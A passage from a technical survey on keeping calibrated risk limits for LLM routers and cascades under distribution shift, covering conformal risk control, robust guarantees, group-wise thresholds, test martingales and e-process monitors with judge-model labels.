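Kotte also tested a rule, based on adaptive conformal inference, that adjusts the threshold after each labelled outcome. The rule is designed to keep the average loss over all inputs at α and counts a withheld output as zero loss, so it targets whole-traffic risk. In the test that split datasets by order, it reduced the number of configurations above the limit from 15 of 25 to 1. In the 16 transfers, it did no better than the fixed threshold. The loss among released outputs exceeded 10% in 14 of them, and the average loss over all inputs exceeded 10% in 11.

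Kotte concludes that adaptation cannot overcome a task that is too hard for the model. But the published update has a simpler problem:

new threshold = old threshold + γ(α − loss)

where γ sets the size of each step. The system releases an output when its score is at least the threshold. A failure therefore lowers the threshold, so the system releases more after a failure when it should release less.

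The rule seems to move in the wrong direction. In eight of the 16 transfers, the system withheld at most 10% of outputs, even though the average loss among the rest was between 43% and 73%. Larger steps should have made it withhold more on such hard data, but the average share withheld fell from 59% to 26% as the step size γ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The good result in the ordered split is also hard to interpret. Under the published update, low losses raise the threshold, so the system could have avoided violations by releasing almost nothing. Kotte reports the counts for that test but not the shares released. These results are therefore weak evidence for or against adaptive thresholds.

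A separate monitor had no violations in the 16 transfers. It releases an output only at thresholds where the outcomes so far indicate that the limit holds, and it requires the outcome of every query, including those whose outputs the system withheld. Kotte reports that it released 65% to 97% of outputs, but those figures come from easier tests, JSON extraction at α = 10% and CoNLL-2003 at α = 40%. On the 16 transfers, it may have met the limit by releasing little or nothing.

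### When the system stops accepting answers

A shift can also make a threshold too strict. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) studied an agent that sorts network traffic into five categories (normal and four kinds of attack), then identifies the attack variant. Only the sorting stage could be tested across datasets, because the attack variants differed. This stage produces a prediction set that should usually contain the right category. On matched data, with α at 10% for the whole agent and 150 or 500 calibration examples, the set missed the right category in 3% to 5% of cases.

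Li fine-tuned and calibrated six open models on each of two datasets, CIC-IDS-2018 and RT-IoT2022, and then ran them on traffic from the other. Each of the 12 tests used 2,000 examples. Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contained the right category, fell to zero in all 12 tests. Two models, each in one test, still ranked the right category first in 77% to 78% of cases. Accuracy was below 30% in the other ten tests.

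| Model | Calibrated on | Tested on | Probability needed to enter the set | Right category ranked first | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | CIC-IDS-2018 | RT-IoT2022 | above 0.9999 | 77.9% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | CIC-IDS-2018 | RT-IoT2022 | 0.986 | 77.3% | 100% |
| Qwen-3 32B | RT-IoT2022 | CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.988 | 10.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2 9B | RT-IoT2022 | CIC-IDS-2018 | above 0.9999 | 0.6% | 95.7% |

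This happened because the fine-tuned models gave the right category a probability close to 1 for almost every calibration example, so a threshold of, say, 0.986 still included the right category often enough. On the other dataset, the models were less confident even when their first choice was right. For Qwen-3 32B, the right category never received a probability above 0.866 in the 2,000 examples. It needed 0.988 to be included, so almost every set was empty.

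In a cascade, zero coverage caused by empty sets would mainly raise costs. An empty set means that no answer met the confidence threshold, so the system would send the query to the strong model rather than act on a wrong answer. The cheap model would handle almost no traffic and cause almost no failures.

The table's last row is the most worrying for a router. Gemma produced a non-empty set for 4.3% of the traffic, about 86 of the 2,000 examples, and none of those sets contained the right category. Each of these sets held only one category, because two categories cannot both have a probability above one half. A cascade that accepted these answers would have a whole-traffic risk of 4.3%, within a 5% limit, but a routed risk of 100%.

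Li recommends recalibrating on traffic from the new environment but reports no results for it. The formula for the maximum share released suggests how much recalibration could help. With a 10% limit on errors among accepted answers, a model that is right 77.9% of the time could handle at most 87% of the traffic, while one that is right 10.5% of the time could handle at most 12%. Reaching either figure would require a score that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

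Salem and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem and did measure the effect of recalibration. They calibrated a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options per question, and applied it to ARC-Challenge. The model answered 28.8% of the ARC questions, compared with 69.5% when they calibrated on ARC itself. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered none. These results show the lost coverage, but they don't include error rates, so they don't show whether the limit held.

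Recalibration on ARC questions alone recovered the loss quickly:

| Labelled ARC questions | Share answered by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 27.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% |
| 250 | 68.2% |
| 500 | 70.4% |

Twenty-five questions are too few for any threshold to pass, because at α = 10% and δ = 5% the Clopper-Pearson bound requires at least 29 answers, all correct.

### How much applies to routers

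The router experiments described earlier did not test shifted data. Uddin and Bauer, Hu and colleagues, and *RACER* each drew their calibration and test queries from the same benchmarks. The same caution applies to some related methods. Yu and Liu (2026), for example, claim no robustness to shift for their image classifiers in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, and they treat a test on a newer version of ImageNet as descriptive only.

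Jung and colleagues came closest to a direct test. Their cascade of judge models usually still met its target on answers from different chatbots, but this was probably a mild shift because the judges were still comparing two chatbot answers.

Some of the findings should carry over to routers. The harder mix of ARC questions raised the error rate because more hard questions passed a fixed threshold, and that can happen whether the alternative to answering is abstaining or calling a strong model. On MMLU, where α was 20%, Uddin and Bauer's threshold sent 9.7% of questions to GPT-4. Sending every GSM8K question to Mixtral would have given a routed risk of 35.4%, so by the formula above, a 20% limit requires sending at least 19% of the questions to GPT-4. An MMLU threshold that still sent only 9.7% of GSM8K questions to GPT-4 would exceed the limit, however well those questions were chosen.

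Other findings depend on where the score comes from. In the prompt experiment, the model's confidence fell, so it answered fewer questions and avoided some of the errors. The confidence score in a cascade could respond in the same way, but the score in Uddin and Bauer's gate could not, because it depends only on the text of the query. If an operator changed Mixtral's prompt, the gate would still send Mixtral the same queries, no matter how many more of them failed.

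Li's result may also not apply to a gate. A logistic regression on text embeddings can give an unfamiliar query a high or a low score, depending on where its embedding falls. The gate could therefore send too many unfamiliar queries to the cheap model as easily as too few.

There is strong evidence that shift can break a calibrated limit, since limits failed both under controlled changes of difficulty and after a simple change of prompt. These experiments are weak evidence of how often this would happen to a router. Kotte's 60% and 88% are shares of configurations, and a configuration counts as a failure whether its risk is 11% or 60%. The 16 transfers use only three pairs of datasets, so their results are far from independent. The experimenters also chose the shifts, and an abrupt change from trivia to Google searches is more drastic than most changes in customer traffic.

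Researchers could test routers directly with the recorded answers in RouterBench. They could calibrate a router on some task families and measure its routed and whole-traffic risk on the others without running any of the models again.

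## Guarantees that hold over a set of possible shifts

Before deployment, an operator who expects the queries to change can name a set of distributions that later traffic might follow, then choose a threshold that keeps the risk within α on the worst of them. This requires no data from the new traffic. However, the guarantee no longer holds if traffic moves outside the set, and a larger set usually leaves fewer queries for the cheap model.

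### A limit on the density ratio

The simplest set contains every distribution in which no kind of query is more than B times as common as it was during calibration. Risk then grows by at most a factor of B, as shown earlier, so the operator calibrates to α/B. With B = 6, keeping whole-traffic risk to at most 5% requires a risk of at most 5%/6, or about 0.83%, on the calibration traffic.

With 999 calibration queries, conformal risk control then permits 7 failures instead of 49. In the easy/hard example, the router sent 75% of queries to the cheap model. Even if it stopped sending hard ones, the 7,200 easy ones would produce 144 failures per 10,000 queries, above the new limit of 83. If the score does not predict which easy queries will fail, the router can send only about 4,170 of them, and the routing rate falls from 75% to 42%.

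This is much more caution than the shift in that example requires. Once hard queries make up 60% of traffic, the stricter router's risk over all traffic is only about 0.4%, because it no longer sends those queries, which became six times as common, to the cheap model.

A limit on routed risk is harder to guarantee, since the routing rate can also fall. If the routing rate might drop to 40%, a 5% limit on routed risk requires whole-traffic risk of at most 2% after the shift, and therefore at most 0.33% before it.

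### Distributions close to the calibration data

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) limits the overall size of the change instead of the largest density ratio. It measures the change with an f-divergence, the average of f(w(x)) over the old traffic, where w(x) is the density ratio and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The set contains every distribution whose divergence from the calibration data is at most ρ. For the chi-square divergence, f(w) = ½(w − 1)², so ρ limits half the variance of the density ratio.

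For this choice, the worst case follows from the earlier formula for the change in risk, Cov(w, L). A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. If the old risk is r and the loss is 0 or 1, this gives

new risk ≤ r + √(2ρ · r(1 − r))

The operator finds the r at which the right-hand side equals α and calibrates to that stricter level. For α = 5% and ρ = 0.01, the level is 2.7%. A shift of this size would take hard queries from 10% to about 14% of traffic. (The paper prints the closed form beside f(w) = (w − 1)², for which the factor of 2 should drop out.)

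For prediction sets, Cauchois and colleagues prove that the worst-case threshold is an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores at a stricter level, which depends on f, ρ and α but not on the data. Coverage falls short of 1 − α by at most a constant divided by n + 1, and a small correction removes the shortfall. The same approach works for a router calibrated with conformal risk control, because the right-hand side above is concave in r and its average over calibrations is therefore at most its value at the average risk.

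The divergence can apply to the joint distribution of queries and outcomes, so the set also includes modest concept shifts. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats changes in the inputs separately from changes in the outcomes for given inputs, which makes the protection less conservative. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives a simpler correction for total variation distance, where a distance of d lowers the guaranteed coverage by d. A router with risk limit α would therefore calibrate to α − d, so with a 5% limit, a distance of 0.05 would require calibrating to zero.

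The operator still has to choose ρ. Cauchois and colleagues suggest basing the choice on the parts of the existing data where coverage is worst. Their procedure slices the calibration data along many random directions. In each direction, it finds the slice with the lowest coverage among those that hold at least a set share of the data, such as a third. It then picks a ρ large enough to restore coverage in most directions. They call this well motivated but heuristic, since future traffic may change in ways that can't be seen in the old data.

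They tested the method on new versions of two image benchmarks, built by the same process as the originals. Standard prediction sets covered the right answer 88% of the time instead of 95% on CIFAR-10, and 80% instead of 90% on ImageNet. The robust sets consistently covered more and were not much larger. In another test, with simulated shifts and ρ fixed at 0.01, the method restored average coverage on five regression datasets where the standard method had fallen short. The measured divergences ranged from 0.02 to 3.65, all above ρ, so the theorem did not guarantee this result.

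### Mixtures of known groups

An operator who can name the groups whose shares will change, such as subjects or customers, can calibrate within each one. If group g makes up a share q_g of the new traffic and has whole-traffic risk R_g, the new risk is

q_1·R_1 + … + q_k·R_k

This is a weighted average of the R_g, so if every R_g is at most α, it is too, whatever the groups' shares. Routed risk is also a weighted average of the groups' routed risks, with weights equal to their shares of the routed queries. Either guarantee therefore holds however the groups' shares change, as long as the distribution within each group stays the same.

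The table compares what is needed to guarantee 5% whole-traffic risk in the easy/hard example. The minimum number of labels assumes conformal risk control and no failures. The last column shows how much of the original 75% routing rate the router could keep, ignoring sampling error.

| Shifts covered | Highest risk allowed at calibration | Fewest labelled queries | Routing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
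| None | 5% | 19 | 75% |
| Chi-square divergence up to 0.01 | 2.7% | 36 | 75% |
| Density ratio up to 6 | 0.83% | 119 | 42% |
| Chi-square divergence up to 1.39 | 0.087% | about 1,150 | 4% |
| Any mix of easy and hard queries | 5% in each group | 19 per group | 74.5% |

A chi-square limit of 1.39 is just large enough to include the shift from 10% to 60% hard queries. It lowers the routing rate so much because the same set includes shifts that concentrate traffic on the rare queries where the cheap model fails. Calibrating by group barely lowers the routing rate here, since the router only has to send slightly fewer hard queries to the cheap model. A 5% limit on routed risk would stop the router from sending any hard queries to the cheap model, because that model fails on 20% of those it receives, and the routing rate would be 72%.

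In *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) route queries between a model that reasons at length and a cheaper one that answers directly, using a separate threshold for each group of queries. The loss measures how much worse the direct answer is than the reasoning model's answer. On MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, with a 5% limit, their method kept every group within the limit, while a single threshold did not. Separate thresholds can also save money, because they can be looser for groups that the cheaper model handles well. The bound uses a normal approximation, so it needs a reasonably large sample in each group.

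Their theorem limits the probability that the guarantee fails for each group separately, but a guarantee for any mix of the groups requires the risk limit to hold in all of them at once. To achieve this, the operator can divide δ by the number of groups, as with repeated recalibrations. With ten groups and δ = 10%, the binomial test for routed risk at α = 5% then needs at least 90 routed queries per group with no failures, compared with 45 for a single group. A cheap model that fails on 2% of queries would pass this test only 16% of the time, so an operator would realistically need several times as many labels.

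Small groups can have too few calibration queries for any threshold to pass. For example, a group with 1% of the traffic supplies only about ten of 1,000 randomly chosen calibration queries. The operator has to send that group's queries to the strong model until it has labeled more of them.

Routed risk can also exceed its limit if the system assigns queries to the wrong group. Suppose a classifier labels 10% of hard queries as easy, and the router sends the cheap model 80% of the queries labelled easy and none of those labelled hard. With 10% hard traffic, routed risk is 2.2%, which is within the 5% limit. With 90% hard traffic, it rises to 10.5%, because mislabelled hard queries now make up almost half of what the cheap model receives. Whole-traffic risk is 1.6% in both cases, so an operator who monitored only that figure would miss the increase.

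New groups of queries cause a similar problem. Suppose 20% of queries go to the cheap model, and a quarter of those are of a kind missing from the calibration data. That new kind makes up 5% of all traffic, so it can add at most 5 percentage points to whole-traffic risk but up to 25 to routed risk. Sending unfamiliar queries to the strong model prevents this if the system detects them.

The mix of queries inside a group can also change. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) simulated a shift towards riskier queries within each group. Their group-based certificate could not detect the shift, and the true risk eventually exceeded the limit. This matters for groups learned from data, such as those Huang and colleagues form by clustering queries by the direct model's uncertainty when no group labels exist. The resulting guarantee covers a change in how common each level of uncertainty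 is, but not a change of subject that makes equally uncertain answers wrong more often.

### Shifts that are linear in chosen features

Groups force the operator to draw sharp boundaries, and difficulty often varies gradually. Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control*, describe each input x by d numerical features, φ_1(x) to φ_d(x), and let the threshold vary with them:

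t(x) = θ_1·φ_1(x) + … + θ_d·φ_d(x)

Calibration chooses the coefficients θ so that, for every feature j, the losses balance:

Σ φ_j(x_i)·(L_i − α) + φ_j(x_new)·(1 − α) = 0

The sum runs over the calibration queries, and the last term counts the new query as a failure. If φ_j is 1 for queries in a group and 0 for all others, and the new query is in the group, the equation reduces to the conformal risk control rule for that group, failures + 1 = α(n + 1), where failures and n count only the group's calibration queries.

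The balance also holds for any weighted sum of the features. Let w(x) be such a sum that is never negative. The new query's real loss is at most 1, so the total of w(x)·(L − α) over all n + 1 queries is at most zero. Exchangeability then gives

E[w(X)·(L − α)] ≤ 0

Dividing this by the average of w shows that the expected risk is at most α when each query's frequency changes in proportion to w(x). The guarantee therefore covers every shift whose density ratio is linear in the features. If one feature estimates difficulty, the guarantee covers a shift towards harder queries in which the density ratio rises linearly with that estimate. It does not cover a surge of moderately difficult questions on one narrow topic unless some linear combination of the features matches that surge.

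The proof for the quick version shown here covers losses that change continuously with the threshold, but a router's loss jumps between 0 and 1. A slower version, which tries every possible outcome for the new query, can handle jumps if queries exactly at their threshold go to the strong model. Both versions require solving for θ again with each new query.

The method is "automatic" in how it chooses features. For images, Blot and colleagues train a neural network on separate data to predict the threshold that each image needs. They remove its final layer and use the remaining outputs as features. In a test on outlining fires in photographs, the target was to find 90% of the fire pixels, and the method found 89.8% on average. Of the pixels it marked, 40.3% were fire, compared with 36.3% under a single threshold. A router might likewise achieve a somewhat higher routing rate at the same risk.

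Each feature adds a condition on the calibration data, so the operator needs many more labels than features. The test on polyp images had 1,024 features but only 798 images for calibration and testing together, too few to support a separate condition for each feature. The image tests used random splits, so they do not measure how well the method works under a shift.

Blot and colleagues left it to later work to try other features and to bound how overcautious the method can be. The language-model studies that followed in 2026, by Huang and colleagues and by Salem and colleagues, use discrete groups instead. Uddin and Bauer's gate, *RACER* and LEC all apply the same thresholds to every query, so none of them yet offers this kind of protection.

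### Why no guarantee covers every distribution

A guarantee that holds for every distribution must hold for every individual query, because later traffic could consist entirely of one kind of query. Suppose one kind makes up 0.1% of the calibration traffic. A sample of 1,000 calibration queries then has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind. If it contains none, the data look the same whether the cheap model always answers such queries correctly or always fails. A router that still sends them to the cheap model could fail on every query after a shift.

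Rarer kinds of query are missing from almost every calibration set, and when the space of possible queries is large, nearly every individual query is that rare. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that a router can guarantee low risk on each query only by sending almost all queries to the stronger model.

Sending each query to the cheap model at random with probability 5% trivially keeps whole-traffic risk at or below 5% on every distribution, even if the cheap model always fails. However, the expected routing rate is also only 5%. This method does not limit routed risk, because every routed query could fail.

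Users who choose queries to mislead a router create a shift outside most of the sets described here, because they can concentrate on queries where the router's score is wrong.

A known limit B on the density ratio may not be enough if the operator also needs a minimum routing rate. Liu and colleagues consider an operator who has labelled old queries and unlabelled new ones, and otherwise knows only B. The operator can count how many new queries the router would send to the cheap model, but cannot tell whether the kinds of query that fail have become more common. With a 50% limit on routed risk and a 50% minimum routing rate, they prove that at any sample size there is a case where the router could safely send 75% of queries to the cheap model, yet any valid procedure refuses to certify a threshold at least half the time.

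In their simulations, a worst-case method certified no threshold in any of 1,024 settings. A method given the exact density ratios certified one in 583 settings. Another method, which estimated how common each of several fixed groups had become, certified one in only 8. The number of samples it needed rose quickly with the number of groups. With about a million samples, it certified a threshold in every run with 4 groups, in 72% of runs with 8, and in none with 16.

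Liu and colleagues also tried the group-based method on real questions, calibrating on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) for use on NewsQA (questions about news stories). They required a model to answer at least 60% of questions with at most 10% of its answers wrong. In 1,000 runs per model, the method never approved Llama-3-8B or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Labels examined afterwards suggested that this was right, since Llama could have answered only about 5% of the questions within the error limit and DeepSeek about 21%. A simpler method with no allowance for estimation error approved Llama in 99.9% of runs, and about 28% of Llama's answers were wrong.

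## Detecting a shift that breaks the guarantee

A robust guarantee covers only the shifts the operator allowed for before deployment, so the operator also needs a way to notice other shifts. One kind of monitor tests whether the queries have changed. It needs no labels and can detect a change within a few dozen queries, but many changes are harmless. Another kind tests whether risk has exceeded α, which is what the operator wants to know, but it needs labelled outcomes.

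In the easy/hard example, the routing rate falls from 75% to 50%. Routed risk rises from 2.72% to 8.48%, exceeding its 5% limit, but whole-traffic risk stays within its limit. An operator who limits whole-traffic risk therefore has no reason to act, even though the queries have changed.

### Testing for a change in the queries

A two-sample test compares a sample of old queries with a sample of new ones. For example, an operator can use the embeddings that the router already computes to measure the distance between the average old embedding and the average new one. The operator then pools the two samples, splits them again at random and remeasures the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the original, the test reports a change.

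The router's scores are easier to track. For each possible score, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of old scores below it with the share of new scores below it, then reports the largest difference. The routing rate is even easier to track, since the operator only has to count how many queries go to each model.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several such signals for language models that choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a news story. When the frequencies of the correct options changed, a test on the model's chosen options detected 95% to 99% of the shifts that tests on its confidence and on embeddings missed. The routing rate is a similar signal because it is also based on counts of decisions.

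A model may still answer an unfamiliar query correctly. In an early design, Saeed and colleagues used the distance between a query's embedding and the old data to help predict errors. This worked for some shifts but failed for others, including knowledge questions that looked familiar but that the model answered wrongly with high confidence.

Ordinary tests also assume that the operator tests once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated recomputing an ordinary confidence bound after every new observation. Each check had a 10% error rate, but the chance that at least one had failed soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the error rate among all the checks restores validity but makes the test much slower to detect a real change.

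### Test martingales

A test martingale allows checks for a shift at any time. It tracks a stake that starts at 1 and grows or shrinks with repeated bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair and the stake doesn't grow on average, so a large stake is evidence of a change.

The operator bets that the routing rate has fallen from 75% to 50%, starting with a stake of 1. The stake is doubled whenever a query goes to the strong model and multiplied by 2/3 whenever one goes to the cheap model. At a routing rate of 75%, the average multiplier is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair. At 50%, the stake typically grows by about 15% per query and reaches 20 after roughly 21 queries. If the rate is still 75%, an alarm that goes off when the stake reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off.

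A routing rate that varies with the time of day would constantly set off such a sensitive alarm. If the operator instead tests whether the rate has fallen below 65%, detecting the same drop to 50% still takes only about 64 queries.

A conformal test martingale checks exchangeability itself, without assuming a particular routing rate. When query n arrives, the operator ranks its router score among all n scores so far and computes

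p_n = (number of lower scores + u · number of equal scores) / n

The equal scores include the new one, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the queries are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, and the values p_n are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. One simple martingale starts at M_0 = 1 and has the update rule

M_n = M_{n−1} · ε · p_n^(ε−1), with 0 < ε < 1

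The average of ε·p^(ε−1) over uniform p is 1, so the bet is fair. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. The stake therefore grows when unusually low scores keep arriving. Podkopaev and Ramdas average over all ε between 0 and 1 so that they don't have to choose one.

*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) introduced the Simple Jumper, a martingale that can detect both low and high p-values. It splits the initial stake equally between a bet on low values, a bet on high values and a reserve that is not bet. In one test, a model trained on white wines began to receive red ones. Three martingales rose sharply soon after the change and reached about 10⁷⁰. The paper suggests retraining the model when any of them passes a set threshold. *Betting on Moments* (2026) bets on the spread of the p-values as well as their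 average, and detected the change to red wine sooner than the Simple Jumper at every alarm threshold.

These martingales can miss shifts, as Podkopaev and Ramdas showed in simulations. If the shift is present from the first observation, the martingale doesn't grow, because the shifted observations are exchangeable with each other. Starting with 100 unshifted observations helped, but most runs still missed a shift that lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. A router operator can reduce this problem by first feeding in the scores of all the calibration queries.

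Slow drifts were also hard to detect, and a harmful drift produced much the same curve as a harmless one. After a lasting shift, the martingale can start to fall again as the new data become normal. Podkopaev and Ramdas used p-values that reflected the model's errors, so a martingale based only on router scores would be an even poorer guide to harm.

### Testing whether risk has passed α

To monitor routed risk, the operator labels a random sample of the queries that went to the cheap model. Let L_i be 1 if the cheap model failed on labelled query i, and 0 otherwise. The evidence after t labels is

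E_t = (1 + b_1(L_1 − α)) · (1 + b_2(L_2 − α)) · … · (1 + b_t(L_t − α))

where b_i is the size of the bet on query i. The operator must choose b_i before seeing L_i, but can base it on all earlier outcomes. Timans and colleagues allow any bet from 0 up to, but not including, 1/α, which keeps every multiplier positive. The operator raises an alarm when E_t reaches 1/δ, where δ is now the allowed chance of a false alarm. The product E_t is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that the operator can check at any time without raising the false-alarm rate.

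Suppose the risk is within the limit, meaning that each labelled query has at most an α chance of failure given everything before it. Then L_i − α averages at most zero and each multiplier averages at most 1, so the expected value of the product never exceeds 1.

Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a false alarm. With δ = 0.05, the alarm level is 20. If the operator stops betting as soon as the product reaches 20, the product's expected value is still at most 1, because every bet was fair or unfavourable. If the chance of ever reaching 20 were 6%, those cases alone would contribute at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 to the expected value, and no other case could offset them because the product is never negative. So the chance is at most 5%, no matter how often the operator checks.

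If the monitor raises no alarm, the risk may still exceed α, because the operator may have collected too few labels to detect it.

### How long detection takes

If the true routed risk is p, the bet that makes the evidence grow fastest is

b = (p − α) / (α(1 − α))

For p = 8.48% and α = 5%, b is 0.73. Each failure then multiplies the evidence by 1.70 and each success by 0.963. The logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

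p · ln(p/α) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − α))

per label, or 0.0106 here. It has to reach ln 20, about 3.0, which takes about 280 labels. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of risk. The last column assumes a routing rate of 50% and an audit of 1% of routed queries.

| Routed risk after the shift | Labels until the alarm | Incoming queries until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | about 3,000 | about 600,000 |
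| 8.48% | about 280 | about 56,000 |
| 10% | about 145 | about 29,000 |
| 20% | about 21 | about 4,300 |

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay depends inversely on how much the shift raises the risk. A monitor therefore detects a large increase quickly but can take a long time to detect a small one. At a failure rate of 8.48%, the cheap model fails on roughly 2,400 queries before the alarm, about 1,000 more than a 5% rate would produce over the same queries. Auditing 10% of routed queries would cut both numbers to a tenth.

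These are optimistic figures, because the operator doesn't know p in advance. Timans and colleagues set the bet from the losses observed so far:

b = (m − α) / (v + (m − α)²)

Here m and v are the mean and variance of those losses. The bet is capped at 1/(2α) and set to zero when m is below α. Even if m and v were exactly right for the shifted traffic, the formula would give b = 0.44 in this example, and detection would take about 320 labels.

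A long safe period can delay detection much more. Suppose the bet is held at 0.73 and 500 labels are collected before the shift, while routed risk is 2.72%. Those labels would shrink the evidence so much that the alarm would need about 1,300 labels after the shift. Setting the bet to zero while the measured risk is low prevents most of this loss of evidence, but successes from before the shift keep the average m low for a while afterward.

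Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every label and raises an alarm when any test does. Running so many tests weakens the false-alarm guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ labels before a false alarm, which could be as few as 20 labels at δ = 0.05. Guaranteeing an average of at least 10,000 labels requires an alarm level of 10,000, which raises the detection time in the example from 280 labels to about 870.

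### Experiments with risk monitors

Podkopaev and Ramdas test a slightly different quantity, the running risk, which is the average risk since deployment began. They compute a lower bound on it that holds at all times simultaneously, and raise an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the sum of a tolerance and an upper bound on the original risk. An operator can replace that sum with a fixed limit such as α.

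In one experiment, an image classifier trained on clean handwritten digits was given distorted ones in batches of 50. A monitor was set to raise an alarm if the error rate rose by ten percentage points. Over 50 runs, the only distortion that consistently triggered the alarm was a random shift in the digits' position, which looks to a person like the mildest of those tested.

Another of their experiments is closer to the case of a calibrated router. They calibrated prediction sets to miss the right label at most 10% of the time, with 95% confidence, and then added fog to the images. With a tolerance of five percentage points, only the thickest of three fog levels consistently triggered an alarm. The lighter fog also changed the images visibly, so a test for any change would have raised unnecessary alarms.

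The running risk responds slowly after a long safe period. After 1,000 labels at a routed risk of 2.72%, it would take another 655 labels at 8.48% to bring the average to 5%, even with no sampling error. Timans and colleagues test the current risk instead, which suits an operator who wants every week's traffic to stay within the limit. Their method also doesn't assume that observations are independent.

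In one of their tests, a detector had to separate ordinary photographs from pictures of house numbers. The share of house numbers in the data rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. Another test used satellite images from later years than the training data, and a third used readings from a ship's turbine as its compressor wore out. In all three, α and δ were 10%. Raising an alarm when the measured average passed α was fast but caused too many false alarms. The e-process kept false alarms within the limit and had the shortest delays of the methods that did so.

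The monitors in these tests received a label after every observation, which is rarely possible for a router. Timans and colleagues also used a window of only the most recent observations, such as the last 50, to speed up detection. They warn that short windows make false alarms more likely.

### Getting labels from live traffic

An operator can't tell from a router's logs whether the strong model would have done better on a query that went to the cheap one. Uddin and Bauer's definition counts only failures that the strong model would have avoided, so an operator who uses it has to run both models on each audited query and grade both answers. An operator who counts every wrong answer from the cheap model needs to grade only that model's answers.

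As with calibration, the audit has to pick queries at random. At the GPT-4 price that Uddin and Bauer used, calling the strong model on 280 audited queries would cost only about $9. Having people grade 280 or 560 answers would cost far more and could take days. The e-process remains valid if labels arrive late, but the cheap model keeps failing in the meantime.

To estimate whole-traffic risk, the operator can sample from all incoming queries and label only the sampled ones that went to the cheap model, since the rest count as zero loss.

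### Labels from a judge model

A judge model can grade far more answers than people can, but its errors distort the risk that the monitor measures. With the label errors described earlier (one failure in five missed, no good answers flagged), a routed risk of 8.48% is measured as 6.8%, and detection takes about 990 judge labels instead of 280 true ones. If the judge misses half of all failures, the measured risk is 4.24% and the monitor will probably never raise an alarm.

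Errors in the other direction cause false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of good answers, a true risk of 2.72% appears as 5.6%, and an alarm becomes certain in the long run. Ville's inequality still holds, but it applies to the risk measured by the judge.

An operator could estimate the judge's errors on old queries and correct for them, but those errors may change when the queries do. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied this for judges that give the probability that an answer is correct. They fitted corrections to these probabilities in one domain, such as mathematics or code, and applied them in another, covering 13 judges, eight domains and 1,176 transfers. A standard correction fitted on the old domain did harm in 34% of transfers, while a simpler one fitted on 16 labels from the new domain did harm in 9%.

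The gap in accuracy between the old and new domains predicted the transfer error poorly. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Each test used only 24 questions, so individual results are noisy, but labels from the new domain had a large advantage.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use a small set of trusted labels to check a correction before relying on it. They first learn a function f that converts the judge's score S, and possibly features X such as the length of the response, into an estimate of the trusted label Y. In each new setting, they collect a few trusted labels and test whether

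E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0

The transport test checks whether a correction fitted on one system still works for another. If the test fails, the evaluator refits the correction or doesn't report an absolute value. On 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, the correction passed for three variants of the original system but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, where the average error was −0.31. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the test measured agreement with a stronger model, not with people.

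An error of 0.31 is much easier to detect than the smaller errors that would still matter for a 5% limit. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, 200 trusted labels give a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. A judge that understates the failure rate by three points would then pass the test about 60% of the time.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep correcting the judge as new labels arrive. In its simplest form, their estimate is

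risk = (judge's failure rate on unlabelled queries) + (true failure rate − judge's failure rate, both on labelled queries)

The judge's terms cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor. A good judge reduces the random error. The labelled queries must come from the same traffic as the unlabelled ones, which a random audit ensures.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small model answering questions, with one true label and 15 judge labels per step. The running risk passed the allowed level at step 280. A monitor that used only true labels raised its alarm at about step 530, and one that combined true and judge labels raised it at about step 500. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and an adjustable weight on its labels, the alarm came at step 450. A good judge therefore cut the delay by roughly a third compared with using only true labels. These tests allowed a 25% chance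 of a false alarm, so an operator who allowed fewer false alarms would wait longer.

### Why queries alone cannot reveal every failure

In the earlier example of a model update, the cheap model's failure rate on routed easy queries rises from 2% to 7% while the queries and the router's decisions stay the same. Any test based on embeddings, the gate's scores or the routing rate is therefore as likely to raise an alarm as if nothing had changed. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect this failure at most 5% of the time, however much traffic it analysed.

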